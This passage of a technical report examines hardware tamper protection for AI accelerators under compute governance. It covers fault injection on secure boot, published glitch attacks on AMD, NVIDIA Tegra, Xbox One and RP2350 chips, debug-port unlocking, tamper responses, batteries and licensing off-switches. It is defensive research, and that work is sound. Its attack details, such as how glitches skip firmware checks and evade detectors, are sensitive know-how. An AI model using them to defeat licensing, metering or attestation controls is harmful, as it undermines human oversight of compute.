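X-rays show where the metal is, not which voltages it carries. An attacker could use them to learn a stack's layout but not to read a key from working memory. Fuses might be an exception, because setting one can change its shape. At a resolution of 15 to 19 nanometres, an X-ray image could in principle show which fuses the factory has set, even through several dies. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this on a bonded accelerator, but the possibility is another reason not to rely on stacking to protect a key stored in fuses.

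Sound is better at finding failed bonds. Woychik and colleagues call acoustic microscopy the main tool for detecting hidden voids and separated layers, although its images are noisy and have poor contrast at fine pitch. In *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues used laser pulses to send sound into a stack of six hybrid-bonded dies. The echoes revealed an interface less than a micrometre below the surface, and their shape may have reflected the quality of the bond. But the researchers first had to polish the sample open at a shallow angle and coat it with aluminium.

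An inspector might use ordinary acoustic microscopy to check whether somebody has disturbed a joint. This would be useful in a tamper-evident scheme, but the method would have to tell attack damage apart from manufacturing voids. Halder and Ray point out that buried layers are hard to inspect without damaging them, so stacking can also hide a malicious change made before delivery.

### Turning the joint into a sensor

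A hybrid bond is a barrier to probing, but it does not trigger an alarm or erase a key if an attacker grinds through the upper die. Its protection is therefore closer to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3 than to Level 4.

A designer could add tamper detection by running a wire back and forth between the dies through the joint, so that removing either die would break the wire. At a 10-micrometre pitch, using 1% of the contacts would provide 100 crossings per square millimetre, or about one every 100 micrometres. A narrow hole could still pass between the crossings, so the dies would also need a mesh in their wiring layers to cover the gaps. The detector would need power.

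Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *3D Integration*, propose a more complete version, which they call an "all around" shield. They would stack two dies back to back, so that their vulnerable backs are on the inside. A shield of metal wires would cover the front of each die, and vertical connections around the edges would join the two shields into a cage. They argue that only 3D stacking makes such a cage possible. They had not built one, and acknowledge that earlier researchers regarded back-to-back stacking as impractical or outside the scope of their work.

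Heat is the main difficulty on an accelerator. With the dies back to back, the upper die's wiring faces the cooler, and the heat has to pass through it. Suppose the wiring is 10 micrometres thick and conducts 2 watts per metre per degree. At the average heat flow in the earlier Rubin example, 0.75 watts per square millimetre, it would add

750,000 × 0.00001 ÷ 2 ≈ 4 degrees,

and considerably more above a hot spot. This may be tolerable, but only if the rest of the cooling system has a few degrees to spare.

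### Where to put a security die

A manufacturer could place a separate security die above the compute die, where it would act as a lid with its own sensors. All of the compute die's heat would then pass through the extra silicon and another bond.

Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that engineers may underestimate the effect of the bond. Based on the share of copper in the two layers of pads, they expected conductivities of about 100 and 20 watts per metre per degree. They measured 1.76 to 4.34 in one layer and 1.14 to 1.75 in the other. The layers were 450 and 550 nanometres thick. With typical values of 3 and 1.5, the temperature difference across the joint in the Rubin example would be

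750,000 × (0.00000045 ÷ 3 + 0.00000055 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.4 degrees.

That is about 16 times the simple estimate, but still small. A security die with 50 micrometres of silicon would add another 0.3 degrees. Its wiring could easily add more than both, so the designer would want as few wiring layers as possible. An attacker would reach this die first, so it would suit a mesh but would be a poor place to store a key.

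Putting the security circuits below the compute die looks more promising, and AMD already has a suitable die there. According to ServeTheHome, the MI455X's base dies contain the large shared cache, the memory controllers and the network that links the parts of the GPU. Everything the compute dies read from HBM passes through the base dies, so a security block there could encrypt or count that traffic. It would also detect reads from the shared cache, which a guarantee chiplet under the HBM would miss.

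A meter that estimated computation only from traffic through the base die could undercount. Cozma and colleagues explain that the MI455X can fetch data once from the shared cache and copy it to several processing units inside a compute die. AMD says this can deliver up to four times as much data for the same cache traffic. The meter would therefore also need trustworthy information from the compute dies, whose backs are exposed.

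A block in the base die would not obstruct the compute dies' cooling, but the base die's heat escapes mainly through the hot compute dies above it. Any sensor or PUF there would have to work at high temperatures that change with the workload, which makes drift and false alarms harder to control.

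## Faults induced through power, clock and debug pins

An accelerator needs power and a clock from outside, so its owner controls both even if the package is perfectly sealed. An attacker can use that control to inject faults while leaving the package intact, so a mesh or a PUF in the enclosure would not react.

### How a disturbance becomes a skipped check

A processor works in steps set by its clock. During each step, signals pass through chains of logic gates, and at the end the processor stores whatever has arrived. The result is correct only if

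delay through the gates ≤ time between clock ticks.

Gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a brief dip in the supply delays their outputs. An extra clock tick shortens the time the gates have to finish switching. In either case, the processor may store a value before it is ready. A pulse from a small coil held near the chip can also cause errors by inducing currents in the wiring.

Many such errors crash the processor. Occasionally, it skips one instruction and continues, as Synacktiv's *How to voltage fault injection* describes for clock disturbances. If that instruction would have rejected firmware with a bad signature, the processor runs the firmware.

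Fault attacks usually target secure boot, the signature check at startup. The check happens at nearly the same moment after every reset, so an attacker can keep trying. The code that starts it is permanently built into the chip, so it is difficult or impossible to patch. If an accelerator's firmware checks licences or meters computation, an attacker who replaces the firmware also replaces those controls. Petrie and Aarne describe fault injection as the most common physical attack on secure boot.

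A low success rate is little protection if attempts are quick. With a three-second attempt that works once in 1,000 tries, the average wait is

3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes.

### Attacks on comparable chips

AMD's server CPUs contain a secure processor that checks firmware and holds the keys for confidential computing. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, disturbed this processor's supply voltage through a regulator on the circuit board. The boot code then accepted the researchers' public key instead of AMD's. The attack worked on three successive CPU generations with about $42 of equipment. Once tuned, it took an average of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes to succeed, depending on the generation. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement.

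The researchers also extracted the secrets behind the CPUs' attestation keys. In its newer design, AMD had tied these keys to firmware versions, so that an update would make a leaked key useless. For each firmware component, the chip computes the secret for a lower version from the one above it:

secret(v − 1) = hash(secret(v)).

Nobody can reverse the hash to get from an old version to a newer one, but the researchers obtained secrets from the top of the chain, which let them compute valid keys for every version. An attacker with these keys could sign false reports without further access to the CPU. NVIDIA's attestation keys also depend on a fused secret, so a fault that exposed it could do similar damage.

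In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a processor for cars and other embedded devices. A fault in the supply voltage re-enabled a factory test program that NVIDIA had disabled with fuses. The researchers could then run their own code with the highest privileges and extract decryption keys. After tuning, the fault usually worked within two seconds. NVIDIA reproduced the attack and told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures, but its statement did not cover data-centre GPUs.

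Countermeasures can fail. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes a 2026 attack by Markus Gaasedelen on the boot code of Microsoft's original Xbox One, about 12 years after the console's release. Microsoft had disabled the debug ports and added random delays. Gaasedelen needed two faults during one startup, each with about a 1% chance of success, so both succeeded about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding reliable settings took millions of attempts. Microsoft cannot patch the affected consoles because the boot code is permanent.

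Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, offered a prize for extracting a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller. The chip had secure boot and glitch detectors, circuits that halt it when they sense a supply disturbance. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four successful attacks, two of which used supply faults:

- Aedan Cullen interrupted the supply to the memory that holds the security settings. The chip reads a known value alongside the settings to detect such faults, but the memory could keep returning that value in place of the real settings. The value happened to turn debugging on.
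- Marius Muench made the chip skip an instruction in its reboot code. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that receives a reboot command, but not the function that carries it out.

Another winner used a laser. Raspberry Pi paid each winner the full $20,000 and lowered its estimate of how well the glitch detectors worked. It later released a revised chip, the A4. According to *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026), the A4 has stronger boot code and a fix for a power-disruption problem in the settings memory.

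An attacker can also use the supply pins to measure a chip's power use, which may reveal a key. Raspberry Pi invited this kind of attack on a hardened encryption program in its second contest. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) reports that the organisers had received no winning entry by 2 September 2026. The paper presents its own key-extraction results, but the organisers have not endorsed them.

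### What is different about an accelerator

A microcontroller draws a fraction of a watt, while Rubin draws more than 2,000 amperes at full power through many contacts. Some of the differences help an attacker, and others make an attack harder.

| Feature | Hinders an attacker | Helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Very high current | Disturbing the main supply takes powerful equipment | The chip quickly drains its own capacitors |
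| Regulators on the board | Little | The owner can adjust, alter or replace them |
| Capacitors inside the package | They smooth out short dips, and removing them means opening the package | Nothing |
| Several separate supplies | The attacker has to find the right one | A fault may reach the security processor without crashing the rest |
| Long, complex startup | Each attempt may take longer | The owner can restart the chip at will |

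Capacitors store charge close to the dies and keep the voltage steady when the supply falters. The time they can do so is

time = capacitance × allowed voltage drop ÷ current.

Suppose the package contains 100 microfarads of capacitance and the chip tolerates a drop of 0.2 volts. If the board stopped supplying current, the capacitors could power the chip for 10 nanoseconds at 2,000 amperes, or for a microsecond at 20 amperes, which might be closer to the current during startup. They would therefore block very short disturbances, but the attack on the Tegra used dips lasting several microseconds.

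An attacker may need to disturb a supply other than the main one. In AMD's server CPUs, the secure processor does not share a supply with the main cores, and the researchers could disturb its supply separately. A small supply usually has less capacitance, which makes it easier to disturb. NVIDIA does not appear to have published which supply feeds the security processors in its data-centre GPUs.

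No one appears to have published a voltage, clock or electromagnetic attack on the secure boot of such a GPU. The nearest result, GPUHammer, uses software to flip bits in a GPU's memory and does not attack secure boot. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, and that the H100 is unaffected because its memory corrects errors internally. The lack of published boot attacks is only weak evidence that these GPUs resist them, because the GPUs cost far more than microcontrollers and few researchers can risk ruining one.

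If a supply fault worked on an accelerator, repeating it across a fleet would be much easier than opening packages. The AMD equipment cost $42, so at that price parts for 100,000 accelerators would cost about $4 million. Bittner and colleagues note that a small device left on the board could repeat the fault at every startup. The owner would still have to develop the attack and hide the devices from inspectors, but would not have to damage any packages.

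### Debug ports and factory test modes

Engineers diagnose a faulty chip through a debug port, which lets them halt a processor and read its memory. An attacker who can reopen this port may therefore not need to replace any firmware. The most common type of debug port is JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, the industry group that defined it.

NVIDIA disables JTAG in confidential mode, but Nertney and Mandakolathur do not say whether it is available in other modes. Because the owner can turn confidential mode off, a governance scheme would need JTAG locked in every mode. NVIDIA also offers a development mode that keeps encryption on but makes the GPU's performance counters readable. These counters can reveal what the chip is doing, so a verifier would have to recognise a GPU in this mode and refuse to send it secrets.

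Locking the debug ports is harder in a package with several dies, because one die can give access to another's test circuits, for example through UCIe's management network. HBM stacks have test connections too. If the manufacturer locked the compute dies but left one input/output chiplet or memory stack open, an attacker might be able to read data as it passed through it. NVIDIA's overview of confidential computing does not explain how the company locks test access across several dies.

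Manufacturers commonly lock test modes by setting fuses before they ship a chip. At startup, the chip reads the fuses to determine whether testing is allowed. On the Tegra X2, this check was the only protection, because the test program accepted unsigned code and the chip's decryption keys stayed readable while the program ran. NVIDIA could have forced an attacker to defeat several protections by requiring signed test code and having the hardware block access to the keys in any test mode.

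A securely stored debug lock can still be bypassed if the circuit that enforces it is weak. The RP2350 keeps eight copies of its debug lock and treats the lock as set if any three of them are. Yet Plin used a laser to reopen debug access on the revised chip with the glitch detectors at their most sensitive setting. The laser targeted a small register that can override the stored lock while the chip is running. The setup cost about $250,000, and the attack required exposing the back of the die, which a tamper sensor in an accelerator package might detect.

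A manufacturer could also cut the test connections permanently before shipping. This would be more secure, but it would be much harder for engineers to find out why a returned package had failed.

### Monitors and their blind spots

A voltage monitor raises an alarm when the supply leaves its normal range. On an accelerator, it must tolerate ordinary dips. If the current suddenly rises by 500 amperes and the supply path has a resistance of 0.1 milliohms, the voltage falls by

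500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 volts.

A monitor sensitive enough to detect every small disturbance would also react to normal work. The designer could use a stricter threshold during startup, when the load is smaller and steadier, and relax it once secure boot finishes.

Even a strict threshold misses some faults. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi hired to test the RP2350, found that the detectors' most sensitive setting caught many supply faults but missed enough to make an attack feasible. Pulses from a coil caused faults without triggering the detectors. The voltage and clock sensors in the Chypnosis experiments had similar gaps.

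NVIDIA has patented a detector that uses the chip's separate power supplies to check one another. If an attacker disturbs one supply, a circuit powered by another can raise the alarm. Buhren and Krachenfels consider this promising but warn that some disturbances might still cause an error without triggering the alarm.

Clock faults are easier to prevent because a large processor normally generates its fast internal clock from a slower outside signal, so an extra tick at the pin does not go straight to the logic. The earliest boot code may run before the internal clock is stable, but a designer might clock it from a separate oscillator inside the chip. An attacker cannot change the temperature quickly enough to target a single instruction. However, an unusual temperature can change how fast the gates switch and make other kinds of fault easier to induce, so the chip should not start outside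 its normal temperature range.

### Regulators inside the package

A regulator inside the package would put final control of the voltage beyond the owner's reach. Knechtel and colleagues cite a design that places regulators in an active interposer and reduces the largest voltage loss by 73.7%. The figure measures how evenly power reaches the circuits, not resistance to attack, but it shows that such regulators can also have a commercial benefit.

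They also produce heat. If regulators with 90% efficiency supplied the whole of Rubin at 2,300 watts, they would add

2,300 ÷ 0.9 − 2,300 ≈ 256 watts

inside the package. A regulator for a one-watt security processor would add only about a tenth of a watt. Regulating just that processor is therefore much more practical, and it could have its own capacitors too.

Encrypting or signing the commands to a regulator on the board would be a poor substitute for regulators inside the chip because, as Buhren and Krachenfels note, an attacker could replace the board's regulator. They add that regulators inside the chip would not stop electromagnetic pulses. Rubin's metal lid should weaken a pulse from above, while the H100's bare dies would be exposed once someone removed the cooler. Secure boot happens before the GPU starts heavy work, so the chip might run without its cooler long enough for an attack.

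### Redundant checks and random delays

Boot code can check a signature several times and stop if any result is wrong. If each fault succeeds with probability p, and the attacker needs k independent faults, the chance of success is

pᵏ.

If an attacker has a 1% chance of bypassing each check, three independent checks reduce the chance of bypassing them all to one in a million per attempt. At three seconds per attempt, success would take 35 days on average. But faults are not always independent, because one long disturbance may affect two checks that run close together. Raspberry Pi also concluded from the RP2350 results that causing several faults was easier than it had thought. The checks must be inside the package, because an owner can replace an external security controller like the one on some H100 boards.

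Random delays make it harder to time a fault. If a check can occur at any of 100 moments, a fault aimed at one of them is a hundredth as likely to succeed. However, Hextree could detect the RP2350's delays from outside the chip, and Gaasedelen used power measurements and other signals to follow the Xbox's startup.

Both defences work better if the number of attempts is limited. Suppose an accelerator sets one fuse at the beginning of every startup, before it checks any firmware, and has 10,000 fuses for this purpose. That allows more than five startups a day for five years. An attack that works once in a million attempts would then succeed on a given package with a probability of only

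1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

An attacker who needed a million practice attempts would also use up 100 packages. The limit would be much less effective against an attack that works once in 1,000 tries. The circuit that sets the fuse would also need protection against faults.

### A separately supplied security die

A security die with its own regulator, clock and monitors would combine several of these defences. It could run slowly and draw little power, which would make abnormal readings easier to recognise. Its designers could also build it to resist faults without slowing the compute dies.

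The weak point would be the connection between the security die and the compute dies. If the security die only sent a signal that allowed computation, an attacker could ignore the security die and cause a fault in the compute die that receives the signal. The security die should instead supply something the compute die needs, such as the key that decrypts its firmware. A fault can make a processor skip a check, but it is very unlikely to produce a 256-bit key. The compute die would have to protect the key after receiving it. As with a PUF key that decrypts firmware, a single decrypted copy of the firmware must not work on every accelerator.

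## Tamper response with and without power

Detecting an attack achieves little unless the accelerator then loses something the attacker wants. The response must also work after the owner has unplugged the machine, since unplugging it is easy and gives an attacker plenty of time.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes draft requirements for protecting AI models from the most capable states. It calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds confidential data unencrypted, including its compute cores. The tamper response may include erasing that data, but each organisation would choose the exact mechanism based on its threat model.

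### Five possible responses

The times and energies below are rough estimates.

| Response | Time | Energy | Reversible? | What the attacker still has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase keys | Microseconds | Almost none | Yes, with new keys | Working dies |
| Refuse to start | Next startup | None | Yes, with a key or licence | Working dies behind a check |
| Erase calibration data | Microseconds | Almost none | Yes, by calibrating again | Working dies that need tuning |
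| Set antifuses across the die | Milliseconds | A charged capacitor | No | Dead dies, plus any keys not yet erased |
| Destroy the die | Very short, if it works | Stored in the enclosure | No | Fragments |

Keys in ordinary SRAM are the easiest thing to erase, because SRAM soon loses its contents without power. Cold slows this loss, which is one reason security modules have low-temperature sensors. Keys in fuses are harder to erase, because a circuit has to set the remaining fuses so that every bit reads the same, which requires power.

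Model weights take longer to erase than keys. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, and overwriting all of it at 22 terabytes per second would take

288 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 0.013 seconds.

That is fast enough to beat a drill, but the memory would need full power throughout. If the attacker cut the supply, the capacitors in the package would run out almost immediately, and the weights would take seconds or minutes to fade. Encrypting HBM would solve this problem because the accelerator would only have to erase one key.

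### Why an accelerator may work without its keys

An accelerator that loses its identity key can no longer sign reports, so a regulator or a cloud customer would stop trusting it. It can still multiply matrices, which doesn't require a secret, so an owner who has openly abandoned the rules and runs its own models may not care about losing the key.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the GPU needs to start up. If the key decrypts shared firmware, however, an attacker who has an unencrypted copy of that firmware doesn't need the key. Petrie and Aarne warn that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

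O'Gara and colleagues also suggest erasing the calibration constants for the chip's external connections. These constants can differ from chip to chip, so a copy from one accelerator might not work on another. But an attacker who obtained the tuning procedure could recalculate them. Many fast connections also tune themselves at startup, so the designer would have to use constants that are hard to measure outside the factory.

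Antifuses are more permanent. An antifuse starts as an open connection, and a high voltage closes it for good. Petrie and Aarne propose embedding thousands or millions of them in a die that works only when they are in a particular configuration. Suppose the response sets 10,000 antifuses, each of which needs 1 milliampere at 5 volts for 100 microseconds. The total energy is

10,000 × 0.001 × 5 × 0.0001 = 0.005 joules.

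Setting 100 at a time would take 10 milliseconds, and a drill advancing one millimetre per second would move 10 micrometres in that time. This would draw 0.1 amperes, which is too much for a typical coin cell, but a capacitor of about one millifarad could supply it. The capacitor and the high-voltage source would both have to be inside the tamper boundary, because disabling either one would prevent the response.

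### An accelerator that starts switched off

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives more detail on the design with thousands of security blocks spread across the die. Each block controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. It also keeps a usage allowance:

1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number, and the owner sends it to a licensing authority.
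3. The authority returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases the allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the logic stops when it reaches zero.

Cutting the power leaves the accelerator switched off, and this requires no battery or alarm. The blocks need only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

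The blocks cannot detect whether somebody has opened the package, but a designer could connect them to a tamper sensor through the identity key. The authority would issue licences only for random numbers signed with that key, and the package would erase the key when it detected tampering. After that, the accelerator could get no more licences. The signing circuit would have to accept numbers only from blocks in its own package. Otherwise, an owner could use an intact accelerator to get licences for an opened one.

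A simpler version might be available sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes checking licences in firmware and estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have three common security features. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. But the firmware is a single point of failure, and an attacker might bypass it with a power-supply fault.

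### Physical destruction

In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed self-destruction after tampering as an open research question. A 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, reported eight tests on the NVIDIA P100, an older GPU. Four destroyed the chip and one knocked it loose. The other three left the chip intact or had no clear effect.

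The speaker argued that destruction gives stronger guarantees than erasing keys and that the method was ready for immediate use. Destruction does have the advantage that it can leave no fused key to read. But the results include each setup only once, so nobody can estimate how often it would fail. The speaker left connecting the method to advanced tamper sensors for future work.

The legal and safety obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Owners would need permits to store and handle the devices, approval to ship them, trained staff to install them, and a safe way to dispose of them. The enclosure would also have to protect people nearby, including anyone tampering with it. Even the lower false alarm rate considered earlier would cause ten accidental activations a year in a fleet of 100,000. Antifuses could disable a chip without any of these dangers, so they look like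 the better choice for governance.

### A battery budget

Most existing security modules use a battery to keep their sensors working when the main power is off. Suppose the sensors and the key memory draw 10 microamperes from a cell that stores 1 ampere-hour. On paper, the cell lasts

1 ÷ 0.00001 = 100,000 hours ≈ 11 years.

IBM's 4769 coprocessor has two coin cells, each with about this capacity. However, lithium coin cells slowly discharge on their own, typically losing about 1% of their capacity a year at room temperature. The loss roughly doubles with each 10°C of warming, so at 60°C it would be about 16% a year.

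| Situation | Effective drain | Cell life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 µA load, no self-discharge | 10 µA | 11 years |
| 10 µA load, cell at 20°C | 11 µA | 10 years |
| 10 µA load, cell at 60°C | 28 µA | 4 years |
| Server powers the sensors, cell at 60°C | 18 µA | 6 years |

The last row is closest to a working accelerator, where heat drains the cell even though the sensors don't draw power from it. A designer should therefore keep the cell away from the dies. This is easier on the 4769, which uses at most 23 watts, than in a package with a GPU that uses 2,300 watts. Warm circuits also leak more current, so a package stored somewhere hot could drain its cell faster than the table shows.

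Soldering the package to its board is another problem, because it takes around 250°C and IBM (2021) warns against heating the 4769's cells above 100°C. The manufacturer would have to add the cell after soldering, and the package would have no battery until then. Some tiny solid-state batteries can survive soldering, but one that stored 0.1 milliampere-hours would power this circuit for only ten hours.

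The 4769's cells are also nearly 8 millimetres thick, while the whole MI300X package is 4.9, so a cell of this kind would have to sit on the circuit board, within the owner's reach. Keys in SRAM would still be protected, because removing the cell erases them. But antifuses need power to be set, so an attacker could remove the cell and wait for the capacitor to drain before opening the package. The package could set its antifuses whenever the battery voltage fell too low, but then a flat battery would permanently destroy an honest owner's accelerator.

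### From the factory to the second owner

A newly assembled package has power only during factory tests. After those tests and before a battery is installed, someone could replace a memory stack or attach a probe without triggering an alarm. Thiergart and colleagues want chip companies to use anti-tamper measures during design, manufacturing and integration, because a back door added at these stages could bypass every later protection.

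**Shipping and storage.** IBM's modules leave the factory with their protection active. Each 4769 has a device key in battery-backed memory. If "tampering or accident" triggers a sensor, the card erases the key and never works again.

IBM therefore gives strict temperature limits for the 4769: −34 to 60°C during shipping, 1 to 60°C in storage and 5 to 40°C in operation. It recommends shipping the card in its original box with foam, a drying agent and gel bags kept at room temperature, and suggests the same packing for a card left in a parked vehicle or an aircraft's cargo hold. IBM set the minimum shipping temperature for the older 4764 at −15°C. In its data sheet for the newer 4770, IBM also warns that exceeding the limits can permanently disable the card.

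A gel-packed box is practical for a card 17 centimetres long, but much less so for a server rack that weighs over a tonne. O'Gara and colleagues compare powered shipping to refrigerated transport. Accelerator makers might use temperature-controlled trucks and supply power on the way.

IBM also says the 4769 has no X-ray sensor, so an airport scanner should not trigger its alarm. X-raying the card to learn its layout before an attack would not trigger it either.

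Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They also want buyers to test a sample of accelerators, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware. Sampling can find widespread changes but is likely to miss a single altered package. If someone has altered one package in a shipment of 10,000, a sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it.

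When the main power fails, a battery has to power the sensors. If they draw 10 microamperes, a day-long outage uses only 0.24 milliampere-hours. The greater danger is that an outage stops the "all OK" signals from every machine in the building, so an owner could cause one deliberately to hide work on a few accelerators. Inspectors would need evidence from the packages themselves when the power returned.

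**Repair.** To replace the 4769's battery cells, a technician first connects a USB cable to keep the memory powered, because any interruption can erase the keys. If 100,000 accelerators needed new cells every four years, technicians would have to service about 68 a day. If even one replacement in 1,000 went wrong, the owner would lose 25 accelerators a year. The manufacturer could avoid this by choosing cells that outlast the accelerator, which O'Gara and colleagues assume has a working life of around three years.

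Ordinary servicing can also trigger an alarm. Thales' *Replacing the SafeNet Luna PCIe HSM Battery* warns that removing the card from its host computer counts as tampering. The same rule on an accelerator would make routine repairs much harder.

**Resale.** A second owner might buy an accelerator whose battery is nearly flat and soon lose the use of the accelerator. The seller also needs to erase private data without erasing the identity key or the rules. IBM's instructions for an earlier coprocessor describe how to disable it deliberately, which sets all protected memory to zero. An accelerator would need separate controls for erasing the owner's data and the keys used for governance.

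Someone might also buy old accelerators for their parts. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. They propose component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in new combinations.

### Covering the time without power

A manufacturer could protect an unpowered package in several ways:

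| Method | Needs a battery? | When it can reveal tampering | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed sensing | Yes | Immediately | Cell life, heat and soldering |
| PUF checked at power-up | No | Next startup | Protects only what its key unlocks |
| Seals with inspection | No | Next inspection | The accelerator keeps working |
| Late loading of keys | No | Does not detect tampering | Protects nothing after loading |

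Maringer and Hiller point out that protection has to last from when a device leaves a trusted factory, though the device may be switched on for only a fraction of that time. This is a strong argument for a PUF, which needs no power between measurements. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* adds that the batteries in older mesh enclosures shorten the device's life.

Once the accelerator is running, a PUF must still be paired with faster sensors. Petrie and Aarne put the sensors' response time at around a millisecond. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using the same sensing circuit for both the PUF and the faster sensing. This combination seems to suit an accelerator better than a battery does, if engineers can build a PUF that tolerates the heat.

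The manufacturer could protect the keys during assembly and shipping by loading them only at the data centre, after the package has been inspected. However, it would be difficult to confirm which package is receiving them. If the package proves its identity with a temporary key, an attacker who stole that key in transit could receive the real ones. A trusted technician may therefore have to load the keys in person. The inspection must also be careful, or the technician might load genuine keys into an altered package.

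Seals are the cheapest of the four methods and would be useful alongside any of the others, but like all tamper evidence, they depend on inspections.

### Malicious and accidental triggers

Anyone who can trigger a tamper response can disable an expensive machine. A careless technician might trigger it by accident, and a saboteur in the data centre could trigger it by drilling into an enclosure or removing a battery. If the accelerators treated abnormal temperatures as tampering, as IBM's cards do, a saboteur who could stop the cooling might disable a whole room at once.

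A hacker could do even more damage by triggering the response remotely, which is why Petrie and colleagues keep its circuits self-contained.

Commercial security modules limit accidental losses by matching the response to the event. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, a mild voltage problem produces a warning that clears itself. A more serious one halts the module, but erases it only if the owner has chosen that policy. Removing the battery or letting it run flat always erases the module. The owner can then restore the contents from a backup.

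A governance scheme could copy the warnings, but it could not let the owner choose the policy or keep a backup of the identity key. The manufacturer could instead inspect the accelerator after an alarm and issue a new key. False alarms would then do less harm, but an attacker might try to deceive or bribe the inspectors. Antifuses would remove that risk, but the damage from a mistake would be permanent.

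Licensing creates similar risks outside the accelerator. Petrie considers what would happen if someone deleted the authority's signing keys, stole them or cut the network. Deleting the keys would eventually stop every accelerator, while stealing them would let the thief issue unlimited licences. Petrie's remedies include backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days. In an emergency, someone could carry licences to the data centre on a storage device.

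Long licences would not help after a power cut, because every block's allowance returns to zero. If a disaster cut both the power and the network, the accelerators would stay off until someone delivered new licences, even after the power came back. Hospitals and other essential users might need a way to get licences locally.

Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the signing keys. If k of n parties must agree, k dishonest parties can issue an improper licence, and n − k + 1 can block a legitimate one. With five parties and a threshold of three, either abuse requires three parties. Raising the threshold to four means that four parties must collude to issue an improper licence, but any two can then shut down the accelerators by refusing to sign.
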